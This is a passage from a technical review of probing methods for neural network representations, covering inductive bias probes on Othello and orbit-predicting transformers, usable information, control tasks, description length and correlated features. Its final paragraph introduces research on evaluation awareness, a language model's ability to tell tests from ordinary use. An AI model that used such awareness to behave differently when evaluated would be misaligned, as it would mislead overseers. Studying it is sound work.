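If the scores measure a useful tendency, networks with higher scores should learn new tasks about the board more easily. Vafa and colleagues tested this with three Othello tasks: predicting which color has more tiles, whether the top or bottom half has more black tiles, and whether black has more tiles along the edge. They combined the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and calculated its correlation with accuracy across the ten trained and untrained networks. The correlations had magnitudes of 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960. Vafa and colleagues concluded that networks with higher scores transfer better.

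These correlations were published without signs, though, and the underlying numbers show the opposite relationship. A higher ratio went with lower accuracy on all three tasks, and the correlation for the edge task is −0.96. The untrained RNN has a large influence on this result. Its D-IB of 0.990 gives it a ratio of 22.8, compared with less than 5 for all the other networks, and it had the lowest accuracy on the edge task, at 81.6%. Without it, the correlation for the edge task is about −0.4. The transfer results therefore do not support the scores.

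In all five kinds of network, the version trained on games was more accurate than the untrained one on every task. The transformer's accuracy at deciding which player had more tiles rose from 75.4% to 95.6%. The trained transformer must have learned something useful about the board that its R-IB and D-IB did not reflect.

### Grouping boards by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also investigated what the networks might use instead of the full board. Predicting the next move requires information about which moves are legal, but many different boards allow the same moves. A network trained on this task might therefore treat those boards alike, just as looking one move ahead on the lattice does not distinguish positions 2, 3 and 4.

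They first fine-tuned a trained network to output the whole board. It made many mistakes, but its wrong boards often had the same legal moves as the correct ones. They then calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and pairs of different states with different legal moves. If the network groups states by legal moves, D-IB should be lower when the legal moves are the same.

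This was true of all five networks in both settings. For the transformer on Othello, D-IB was 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different ones. The RNN had the largest difference on Othello, with 0.521 and 0.798.

Legal moves don't fully explain the low overall scores. A network that relied on them alone would give the same answer to any two boards with the same legal moves, so its D-IB for those pairs would be zero, but such pairs are too rare to lower the overall score much. The transformer's D-IB on Othello was 0.624 over all pairs and 0.625 over pairs with different legal moves, so nearly all of the shortfall from 1 came from pairs of boards that a network tracking legal moves should have distinguished.

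A network that confused neighbouring positions would also show this difference, because two positions with the same legal moves are on average 1.3 steps apart on the lattice, while two with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. A better test would compare pairs of positions that are the same distance apart, such as positions 1 and 2 with positions 2 and 3.

Networks that group states by legal moves may also represent the individual states. Beckmann and colleagues found both in the taxi network. They sorted Manhattan's intersections by legal moves into 104 groups. For 91% of intersections, the network's representation was closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other. The activations also identified the exact intersection, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. In a smaller version of the network, the groups formed early in training and the individual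 intersections became distinguishable later.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that grouping by legal moves is useful. When the network mistakes one intersection for another with a similar representation, its next move is usually still legal, and it can then correct its position. They did not apply the inductive bias probe or study Othello, so their results do not explain the scores that Vafa and colleagues measured. But the results show that such grouping is not evidence that a network lacks the full state.

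### Scoring states that vary continuously

R-IB and D-IB require each pair of inputs to be in either the same state or different ones. In a solar system, the state is a set of continuous quantities, and two inputs are almost never in exactly the same state. Vafa and colleagues therefore developed a general version that measures how well the predictions for one input can be calculated from those for another:

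Î(x_i, x_j) = −min over h of E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(x_i)), m_D(x_j))]

Here ℓ is a loss such as squared error, E_D is the average over datasets, and h belongs to a set of functions that the experimenter chooses. The value is highest when the two predictions rise and fall together across the datasets.

To find out what this value should be, the experimenter also fits an oracle to each dataset. The oracle receives the true state and chooses the best function g from a permitted set, such as all linear functions:

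m*_D = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(g(φ(x)), y) over D

The same calculation on the oracle's predictions gives I*(x_i, x_j). The experimenter sorts the pairs by I* and averages Î within each range. If the network generalises as the oracle does, the average Î in each range equals the average I*, so a plot of one against the other follows a 45-degree line. With yes-or-no labels and finitely many states, I* takes only two values, one for pairs in the same state and one for the rest. The general version then reduces to R-IB and D-IB, apart from a change of sign.

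### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues mainly applied the general version to a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had a sun and up to ten planets, whose coordinates the network received as a sequence. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had the network predict the next bin, as a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about one-thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had not moved.

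The postulated state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues created 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the answer was a random linear function of this state, and fine-tuned the network on each dataset. The results were far from the 45-degree line. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

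Part of this failure might be unavoidable, because a planet's orbit reveals little about its own mass. Vafa and colleagues addressed this with a second experiment, in which the two bodies in each system had similar masses and both moved around their common centre. They also labelled two points on every trajectory, so the network only had to fill in the remaining points, where the masses were the same. The results were still poor.

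In the first gravitational-force test, the original network received the correct force between planet and sun for 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, but it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. A simple oracle that copied the forces from the two most similar states did well with the same labels. In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula in each of five samples, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. It recovered Newton's law every time when given the oracle's predictions.

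Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formula search may instead be unstable. If the predictions follow no simple law, the search may fit a different strange formula to each sample even though the network computes the same function throughout. In either case, the network had not generalised according to Newton's law.

They also gave three language models from 2025 a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, then asked for the force at the others. Most of the answers were poor, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and much more capable models have since replaced those three.

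### Kepler's law or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued in *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026) that the failure came from the way Vafa and colleagues set up the training. Dividing the coordinates into 7,000 bins turns them into unrelated symbols, so the network must learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the published network had learned this only partly. A linear probe predicted a bin's true position from its learned vector with an R² of 0.86. In smaller experiments, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

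They consider this poor map decisive because the network can't calculate a gravitational force without accurate distances, but that conclusion is probably too strong. A linear probe can miss positions stored in a curved format, as they acknowledge. The network also could hardly have forecast the orbits so accurately without using precise positions in some form.

Liu and colleagues' solution was to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Liu's group traced the problem to small errors that accumulate when the network bases each prediction on its previous ones, often sending the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network more robust to its own errors. With the best amount of noise, plain numbers gave more accurate forecasts than bins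 for every amount of training data.

When given the previous 100 positions, the network still did not learn Newton's approach. A linear probe recovered the parameters of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian model, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, because the network appears to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue it. When the network was given only two positions, the probe recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

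The effect of a short context follows from the equations of motion. If r_t is the planet's position at time t, a_t its acceleration and Δt the time between observations, then approximately

r_{t+1} = 2r_t − r_{t−1} + a_t Δt²

A network given only r_t and r_{t−1} already has the first two terms and must work out the acceleration, which is the gravitational force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it can use the shape of the whole orbit instead. The longer input also gave more accurate long-range forecasts, probably because many positions average out the noise.

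These results show that training design strongly affects which quantities are easy to read from a network. They are weaker evidence that the network discovered Newton's law. Every planet in this dataset orbits the same sun, so the network never has to learn how the force depends on mass. More importantly, Liu and colleagues used linear probes on the network's activations, not the inductive bias probe. Nobody yet knows whether their network would generalise correctly if fine-tuned on a few forces, the test the original network failed.

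The two descriptions also define the same states. Around a given sun, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine the velocity. R-IB and D-IB depend only on which inputs share a state, so they could not distinguish a Keplerian network from a Newtonian one. The general version can, because the experimenter also chooses which functions of the state the oracle may use. Allowing simple functions of position and velocity favours a Newtonian network, while allowing simple functions of the ellipse's parameters favours a Keplerian one.

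### Low scores and fine-tuning

A low score on the inductive bias probe may result from the fine-tuning, even if the representation contains the postulated state. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) gives an example of fine-tuning bypassing information that was easy to read. Park trained small transformers on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as calculating the distance between two cities. The networks never received the cities' coordinates, but a linear probe could recover them.

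Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned a network on a single task that involved them. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. When the fine-tuning data combined two tasks, a linear probe trained on real cities located the invented ones with errors nearly ten times larger if one of the tasks was distance than if neither was. A network trained on the invented cities from the beginning represented them as accurately as any others, so the difficulty came from the fine-tuning.

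Park's experiment adds new cities instead of new functions of existing states, so it does not directly test the inductive bias probe. But *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* describes a similar problem in language models. If one feature is much easier to extract than another, a fine-tuned model may rely on the easier one even when a probe could find both.

A low score therefore does not show that the state is missing, and Vafa and colleagues don't claim that it does. They describe the method as a test of how a network learns rather than of what its fixed representation contains. An experimenter could test the representation by training an ordinary probe on frozen activations to predict the same random functions of state. If the probe succeeds where fine-tuning fails, the information is probably present but the network does not rely on it when it learns.

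Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider propose a different test, which requires no fine-tuning and applies to networks that predict their own next representation, as some systems for controlling robots do. They call such a network faithful if the predicted representation matches the one the network later computes from the actual observation, and if different states never have the same representation. An experimenter can check the first condition without knowing the true states. However, a network that gives every input the same representation would pass that check, just as a constant answer gives a perfect R-IB. The experimenter must therefore check the second condition too, which requires the true states or a hypothesis about them.

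Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three systems on simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Some completed the tasks well even though their predicted representations were inaccurate after only a few steps. They also built an artificial case in which a probe could read the state perfectly but the predictions of how it would change were wrong, which shows that a network can represent the current state accurately without being able to predict the next one.

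The inductive bias probe also needs a hypothesis about the hidden state, which Vafa and colleagues list as a limitation. An experimenter can compare several candidates, as they did with boards and legal moves. But if a network generalises according to a state that nobody has proposed, it may score poorly on every candidate, and the experimenter will not be able to tell from the scores what that state is.

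## Telling what the representation holds from what the probe learns

A high score on any of these tasks may come from the probe instead of the representation. As with the encrypted photographs, a powerful enough probe can succeed even if the network has done nothing towards solving the task. Researchers test for this by specifying which probes they allow and measuring how much the probe had to learn.

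### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined information relative to a class of probes, V. Each probe f in the class receives a representation z and assigns a probability f[z](y) to every possible answer y. The lowest average log loss that any probe in the class can reach (or get arbitrarily close to) is

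H_V(Y | Z) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[Z](Y)]

H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for a probe that receives no representation and must give the same probabilities every time. The usable information is the difference between the two:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

Every class V must include functions that ignore the representation, so usable information is never negative. If V contains all possible functions, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear functions and the loss is squared error, usable information equals R² times the variance of the answer, so the R² of a linear probe also measures it.

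The result can depend entirely on the class. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, a and b, each set to 0 or 1 by its own fair coin flip. The task is to compute their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Both answers are equally likely, so H_V(Y | ∅) is 1 bit.

A linear probe computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and converts it into a probability that the answer is 1. Whatever the weights, the four possible scores satisfy

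s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)

The probe should give low scores to the inputs on the left, where the answer is 0, and high scores to those on the right, where it is 1, but the two sums are always equal. Log loss penalises a confident mistake more than it rewards an equally confident correct answer. The loss is therefore lowest when the probe scores all four inputs 0, which gives each a probability of 50%. The loss stays at 1 bit, so the usable information is zero.

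A network with two hidden units can compute a + b − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. Scaling up its output brings the probabilities arbitrarily close to certainty, so the loss approaches zero and the usable information is 1 bit.

Measuring accuracy gives yet another result. A linear rule that answers 1 unless both numbers are 0 is right for three of the four inputs, even though the usable information for linear probes is zero.

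Processing can increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. If a later layer adds the product ab to the representation, a linear probe can compute a + b − 2ab, and the usable information for linear probes rises from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage of their definition, because making information easier to use is much of what deep networks do. They also prove that experimenters can estimate usable information reliably from samples if the class of probes is simple enough. For linear probes with bounded weights, their upper bound on the estimation error halves when the number of examples quadruples.

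The definition makes a claim about content more precise, but it doesn't rule out that the probe computed that content itself. In the XOR example, the small-network probe finds 1 bit of information about the XOR, although the representation holds only the two coin flips and the probe computes the XOR from them.

### Random labels for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes using a control task to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The control task has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task, but its labels are arbitrary.

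Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which sorts words into 45 categories such as singular noun or past-tense verb. To build the control task, a program draws one of the 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary, with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags. The word gets that tag everywhere it occurs, so if the program draws "adverb" for "dog", then "dog" is labeled an adverb in every sentence.

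Because the program draws each tag independently, neither the tags of other words nor the surrounding sentence helps predict the tag of "dog". The probe can do better than guessing only by identifying the word from its vector and using the tag it memorised in training. The highest possible accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus whatever guessing achieves on the rest.

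Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 39,832 training sentences. They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small networks with one or more hidden layers.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
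| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the control tags. A hidden layer of 10 units did almost as well on the real tags, so most of the extra capacity was evidently unnecessary for tagging. Training on fewer sentences also increased selectivity, with little loss of tagging accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and units during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it mostly failed to make MLPs more selective.

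Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the control tags right, so using a linear probe does not rule out memorising. The probe has about 46,000 weights, enough to memorise a lot about a vocabulary.

The choice of probe was less clear on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. An MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang think the MLP may still be the better choice for some purposes, because its higher accuracy on the real task suggests that the simpler probe cannot extract all the grammatical information.

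Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relies more on word identity in the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

### Whether memorising should count against a probe

Pimentel and colleagues question whether experimenters should penalise a probe for memorising, since people also memorise much of what they know about words. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters, which returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that do badly on a trivial task. Control tasks also lack the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb.

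They recommend using the most accurate probe available. The log loss of any probe q gives a lower limit on the mutual information between the tag T and the representation R:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

where H_q(T | R) is the probe's average log loss. A better probe brings this limit closer to the true value. From this point of view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation containing the answer.

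The two groups also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the MLP mislabelled words like "Systems" in a company name as plural proper nouns more often than the linear probe did. They suspect that the MLP detected the plural ending and the proper name separately, then combined them itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP made fewer errors overall, so an experimenter who relied on the simpler probe would be misled more often.

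Pimentel and colleagues' objection is convincing if the claim is only that the information is present. Memorising matters for a stronger claim, such as that the network has sorted words into nouns and verbs. Even if the network had not sorted them, a probe could recognise each word and recall its usual tag. This would give high accuracy because, as Pimentel and colleagues point out, most words are not very ambiguous. They accept that many researchers want to know how easily a probe can extract the information, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

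Their baseline is a control function, which keeps the word but discards its context, as in their comparison of BERT with fastText. According to Belinkov, later work found this kind of comparison almost equivalent to selectivity, both in theory and in experiments. The practical difference is probably smaller than one would expect from the argument.

### Control accuracy depends on the representation too

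Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and on a copy with random weights. They used an MLP, a linear probe and their own method, prompting, which adds 200 trained vectors to the start of the input and has the frozen network produce the tag as its next word.

| Method | Real tags, trained network | Control tags, trained network | Real tags, random network | Control tags, random network |
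|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| MLP | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. With all three methods, it was lower on the random network than on the other network, and with prompting it fell almost to 6.6%, the accuracy from always giving the most common control tag.

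The two checks on a probe also disagree here. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. By that measure, prompting learns the most by itself, yet it learned almost nothing on the random network. This may be partly because the added vectors change the activations inside GPT-2, so prompting can use the network's processing to memorise tags.

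Control accuracy therefore measures how easily a particular probe can recognise words in a particular representation. It is still useful for choosing between ordinary probes on one representation, but selectivity is a poor way to rank different representations. A representation that made words easier to recognise would have lower selectivity even if it distinguished nouns from verbs equally well, and this problem affects the comparison of ELMo's layers.

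### Inputs that never repeat

Random tags for words are still in use, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). But constructed tasks often concern whole sentences or photographs, and Belinkov considers it unclear how to extend the method to them. Unlike a word, a sentence or photograph usually appears only once across the training and test sets, so the probe can only guess the random labels in the test set. Subtracting its control accuracy then amounts to subtracting chance accuracy.

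This probably happened in Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*. In one task, a probe had to decide from the vectors of two country names whether the countries share a border. Its accuracy ranged from 81% to 87% across six language models. As a control, they shuffled the answers across pairs of countries, and accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%. This shows that guessing achieves about 50%, but it doesn't show how much the probe could have memorised about individual countries.

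A better control would keep the structure that a probe could exploit. For instance, the experimenter could shuffle the country names on the map and derive the borders from the result. Each country would then have a consistent but arbitrary set of neighbours, so a probe could learn something about it from the training pairs that would help with the test pairs. More generally, a control task needs some unit that recurs in both the training and test sets, such as a word, a country, or a video that supplies several frames.

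*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that no control is needed for probes that count the characters in a word, partly because the number that identifies a word to the model does not reveal its spelling, and partly because the probe is a single linear layer. However, the count is fixed for each word, so a probe that saw the word in training could recall the count. The argument therefore works only if all the test words are new. A single linear layer can also memorize, since one learned 71.2% of Hewitt and Liang's control tags.

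### The cost of sending the labels

Accuracy after training gives no indication of how hard the task was to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by imagining a sender and a receiver. Both have all the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels, and their main method for calculating it works as follows:

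1. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. This costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. The sender and receiver each train a probe on the labels sent so far. They use the same design, random seed and training procedure, so they end up with the same probe.
3. The sender uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
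4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

Nobody has to send anything in practice. The experimenter trains the probe on growing portions of the data and adds up its losses:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and p_i(block i + 1) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels in the next block.

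Suppose 16 labels, each 0 or 1, are split into blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8. The real labels follow a simple pattern in the representation, but the probe has to memorise the control labels. For simplicity, assume the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Block | Labels | Real: probability | Real: bits | Control: probability | Control: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
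| 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 2.58 |
| Total | 16 | | 3.84 | | 9.52 |

After training on all 16 labels, the probe might do equally well on both tasks, so accuracy would not distinguish them. The description length is longer for the control task because the probe needed more examples to learn the control labels, and each early mistake added to the total.

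Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment using the MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one of the least selective probes. Without any probe, sending the tags would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Length, real | Length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

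The control tags took more bits to send at every layer, including layer 0, where the probe was more accurate on them than on the real tags. Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy gives the wrong result there, but the probe was less accurate on the real tags because layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so a probe can't tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb. A word's control tag never changes, so it isn't ambiguous in this way. The probe still learns the real tags faster, presumably because words with similar uses have similar vectors.

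A second method, which also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar lengths. It removes unnecessary units from the probe during training. At layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags but 272 and 260 for the control tags.

Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at layer 0. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, while description length was always greater for the control. Changing only the random seed could reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by description length.

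The method's results still depend on both the probe and the representation. A linear probe would need a full bit for each XOR label, however many labels it had been trained on. The length for the control tags more than doubled from layer 0 to layer 2, which again suggests that words become harder to recognise in later layers. The gap between real and control lengths therefore has the same weakness as selectivity when used to compare representations.

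### How much data the probe needs

Description length also depends on the number of labels sent. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows this by plotting the probe's loss on new data against the number of training examples. The usual probe score is this curve's height at a given number of examples, description length is the area under the curve up to that number, and mutual information depends on the height the curve approaches with unlimited data and a sufficiently powerful probe.

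Two such curves can cross. Whitney and colleagues give an example based on parity, which extends XOR to more bits. Each input has 100 random bits, and the answer is whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. One representation is a single bit that matches the answer 90% of the time, and the other is the original 100 bits.

With 20 training examples, a probe can reach 90% accuracy from the single bit but only chance accuracy from the original bits. However, each example gives one equation about which bits belong to the subset, and 100 independent equations determine the subset. Slightly more than 100 examples are therefore nearly always enough for a probe that solves these equations to reach perfect accuracy from the original bits. An ordinary neural network would probably need far more examples.

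Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they compared three representations of handwritten digits.

| Representation | Loss after 60 examples | Loss after 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features from a network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Original pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Features from an autoencoder trained on digits | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |

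The autoencoder was best with 60 examples and worst with 31,936. On a tagging task with ELMo, the ranking of layers by description length also changed with the number of labels. With 461 labels, layer 0 had the shortest description length, at 885, compared with 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2. With 474,838 labels, layer 0 had the longest, at about 92,400, compared with 52,600 for layer 1 and 65,500 for layer 2. The stability that Voita and Titov found across probe designs does not extend to dataset size.

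Whitney and colleagues therefore fix a target loss, ε, and count the examples a probe needs to reach it, as in the last column of the table. They also propose surplus description length, which adds up only the part of the loss above the target:

Σ max(0, L(n) − ε)

where L(n) is the expected loss after n examples. If there is too little data to reach the target, the result is only a lower limit. With 60 examples, the count for all three representations of the digits is "more than 60", which avoids ranking them too early.

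The experimenter has to choose ε, and a value below the lowest possible loss would make both measures infinite. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the original inputs and using its loss as ε. Constructed tasks make the choice easier when the answers follow exactly from the input, because the lowest possible loss from the input is then zero. A representation may still have lost information needed to reach ε.

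### Separating position from content

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted control tasks to a problem where the recurring unit is a position in a text. They studied chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering.

To obtain the labels, they took the model's activations at one point in its written reasoning and inserted them into a second run, in which the prompt asked for the answer alone. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. They did this for 9,120 questions from 25 sets, including arithmetic, logic and film recommendations, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

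For each question set, they trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations. They put all the activations from a given question in either the training set or the test set, so the probe was never trained on part of a test question's reasoning. They measured the probe's AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random recovering example than to a random failed one. The average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

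A probe could partly predict which activations recover the answer without detecting anything about the solution. Activations from earlier in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe that detected only how far the model had got could predict "recovering" near the start. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls to test for this.

The origin control follows Hewitt and Liang closely. It gives every position a fixed random label, so the tenth word of the reasoning might always be labeled recovering and the eleventh failed. The probe can learn these labels only by decoding the position. Its average AUROC was 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen, so a linear probe can decode some information about position from the activations.

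The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. If 40 of 100 questions have a recovering label at position 10, 40 still do after shuffling, but which 40 is random. The probe can then learn how common the recovering label is at each position, but not which questions have it. Its average AUROC was 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, far below the 0.84 and 0.80 on the real labels.

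This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position. The within-position control is more relevant than the other control because it preserves the actual relationship between position and success. The real score was higher than this control's for all 50 combinations of model and question set.

Generalisation to other question sets also supports this conclusion. A probe trained on one set and tested on another scored above chance in 587 of 600 pairs for each model, with an average AUROC of 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen. The within-position control probes averaged only 0.52 and 0.51. The probes therefore learned more than a list of facts about one set of questions.

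### Combining scores from many tasks

A task family may produce hundreds of scores, and how an experimenter combines them can change the conclusion. Using the same class of probes for every task makes the scores comparable. If one task had a linear probe and another an MLP, the difference between their scores could come entirely from the probes, as in the XOR example. Probes of the same class can still have different settings. For example, Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the penalty on large weights separately for each question set, using only training data, and gave the control probes the same penalty.

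Each task also needs its own baseline. Suppose a probe scores 92% on a yes-or-no task where 90% of the answers are "no", and 60% on a task with ten equally common answers. Always giving the most common answer would score 90% on the first task and 10% on the second. The probe removes only 20% of the baseline's errors on the yes-or-no task (from 10% to 8%), but 56% on the ten-answer task (from 90% to 40%), so the 60% score is stronger evidence than the 92% score.

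Liétard and colleagues use this kind of ratio for tasks with numerical answers, taking the error on shuffled answers as the baseline:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

The ratio can mislead if the baseline is unusually poor. When a linear probe was used to predict the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of the six models, at 0.37, although its error on the real task was the largest. Its error on the shuffled answers was even larger. The original score and the baseline are therefore worth publishing along with the ratio.

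Usable information already subtracts a baseline, because it compares the probe with one that is given no representation. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) lists the common scale of bits as the measure's main strength. But adding bits across tasks gives more weight to tasks with more possible answers, since a task with ten equally likely answers can contribute up to 3.3 bits and a yes-or-no task at most 1. Dividing each result by the task's H_V(Y | ∅) gives the fraction of uncertainty the probe removed, and averaging these fractions weights all tasks equally.

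An average can hide large differences between question sets. Qwen's average AUROC is 0.80, but its score is 0.93 on questions about geometric shapes and 0.52, barely above guessing, on questions about causes. Twenty-five scores of 0.80 would give the same average but support a much broader claim about what the activations contain. Mehrafarin and Konstas publish the score and both controls for every question set, so readers can see the weak result on causes. An average can also hide differences between inputs within a task, since the usable information for a single input can be negative if the probe would have done better by ignoring the representation.

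Standard errors for the scores will also be too small if they treat overlapping tasks as independent. Mehrafarin and Konstas faced this problem when they tested whether probes generalise better between question sets that require the same type of reasoning. The average AUROC for Llama was 0.71 between sets of the same type and 0.65 between sets of different types, but each set appeared in many of the pairs. They therefore shuffled the reasoning types among the 25 sets 100,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. None of the shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one.

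## Ruling out a correlated feature

A probe that can memorise very little may still get a high score by reading a feature that usually has the same value as the intended one. Woehrer's network did this when it followed the JPEG grid. The main way to rule this out is to find or build inputs on which the two features have different values.

### A score of 90% from the wrong feature

Suppose the task is to say whether a photograph shows a boat. An experimenter has 1,000 photographs, half of them with boats. Most of the boats are on water, and most of the other photographs contain no water.

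| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 450 | 50 |
| No boat | 50 | 450 |

A probe that detects only water, and outputs "boat" whenever it does, classifies 450 + 450 = 900 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, or 90%. It misclassifies all 100 photographs in the conflict cells, which show boats on land or water without boats. If the experimenter chooses new photographs so that each cell holds 250, the probe's accuracy falls to 50%.

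| What the probe's answer follows | Original table | Balanced table | Conflict cells only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Boat, with 10% errors in every cell | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Water | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Absence of water | 10% | 50% | 100% |

In the original table, a probe that detects boats imperfectly looks the same as one that detects only water. The conflict cells aren't enough by themselves, because a probe that outputs "boat" whenever there is no water gets a perfect score on them (last row). Publishing the accuracy in all four cells is safest.

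A representation can contain information about boats even when a probe scores 50% on the balanced table, because the score reflects only what the probe relied on. Suppose the representation shows exactly whether there is water, but its sign of boats is noisy and is right 80% of the time in every cell. In the original photographs, water makes a boat nine times as likely as no boat, while the noisy sign changes the odds by a factor of only four, so the best guess follows the water whenever the two disagree. A probe trained on these photographs will therefore answer exactly as a water detector would, but if the experimenter retrains it on balanced photographs, it can reach 80%. Balancing the training set as well as the test set thus shows whether a probe can predict boats without relying on the rival feature.

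### Crossing the target with the rival

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applied both kinds of balancing to evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. Earlier researchers had trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' requests. But benchmark questions usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, so a probe could succeed by recognising the format.

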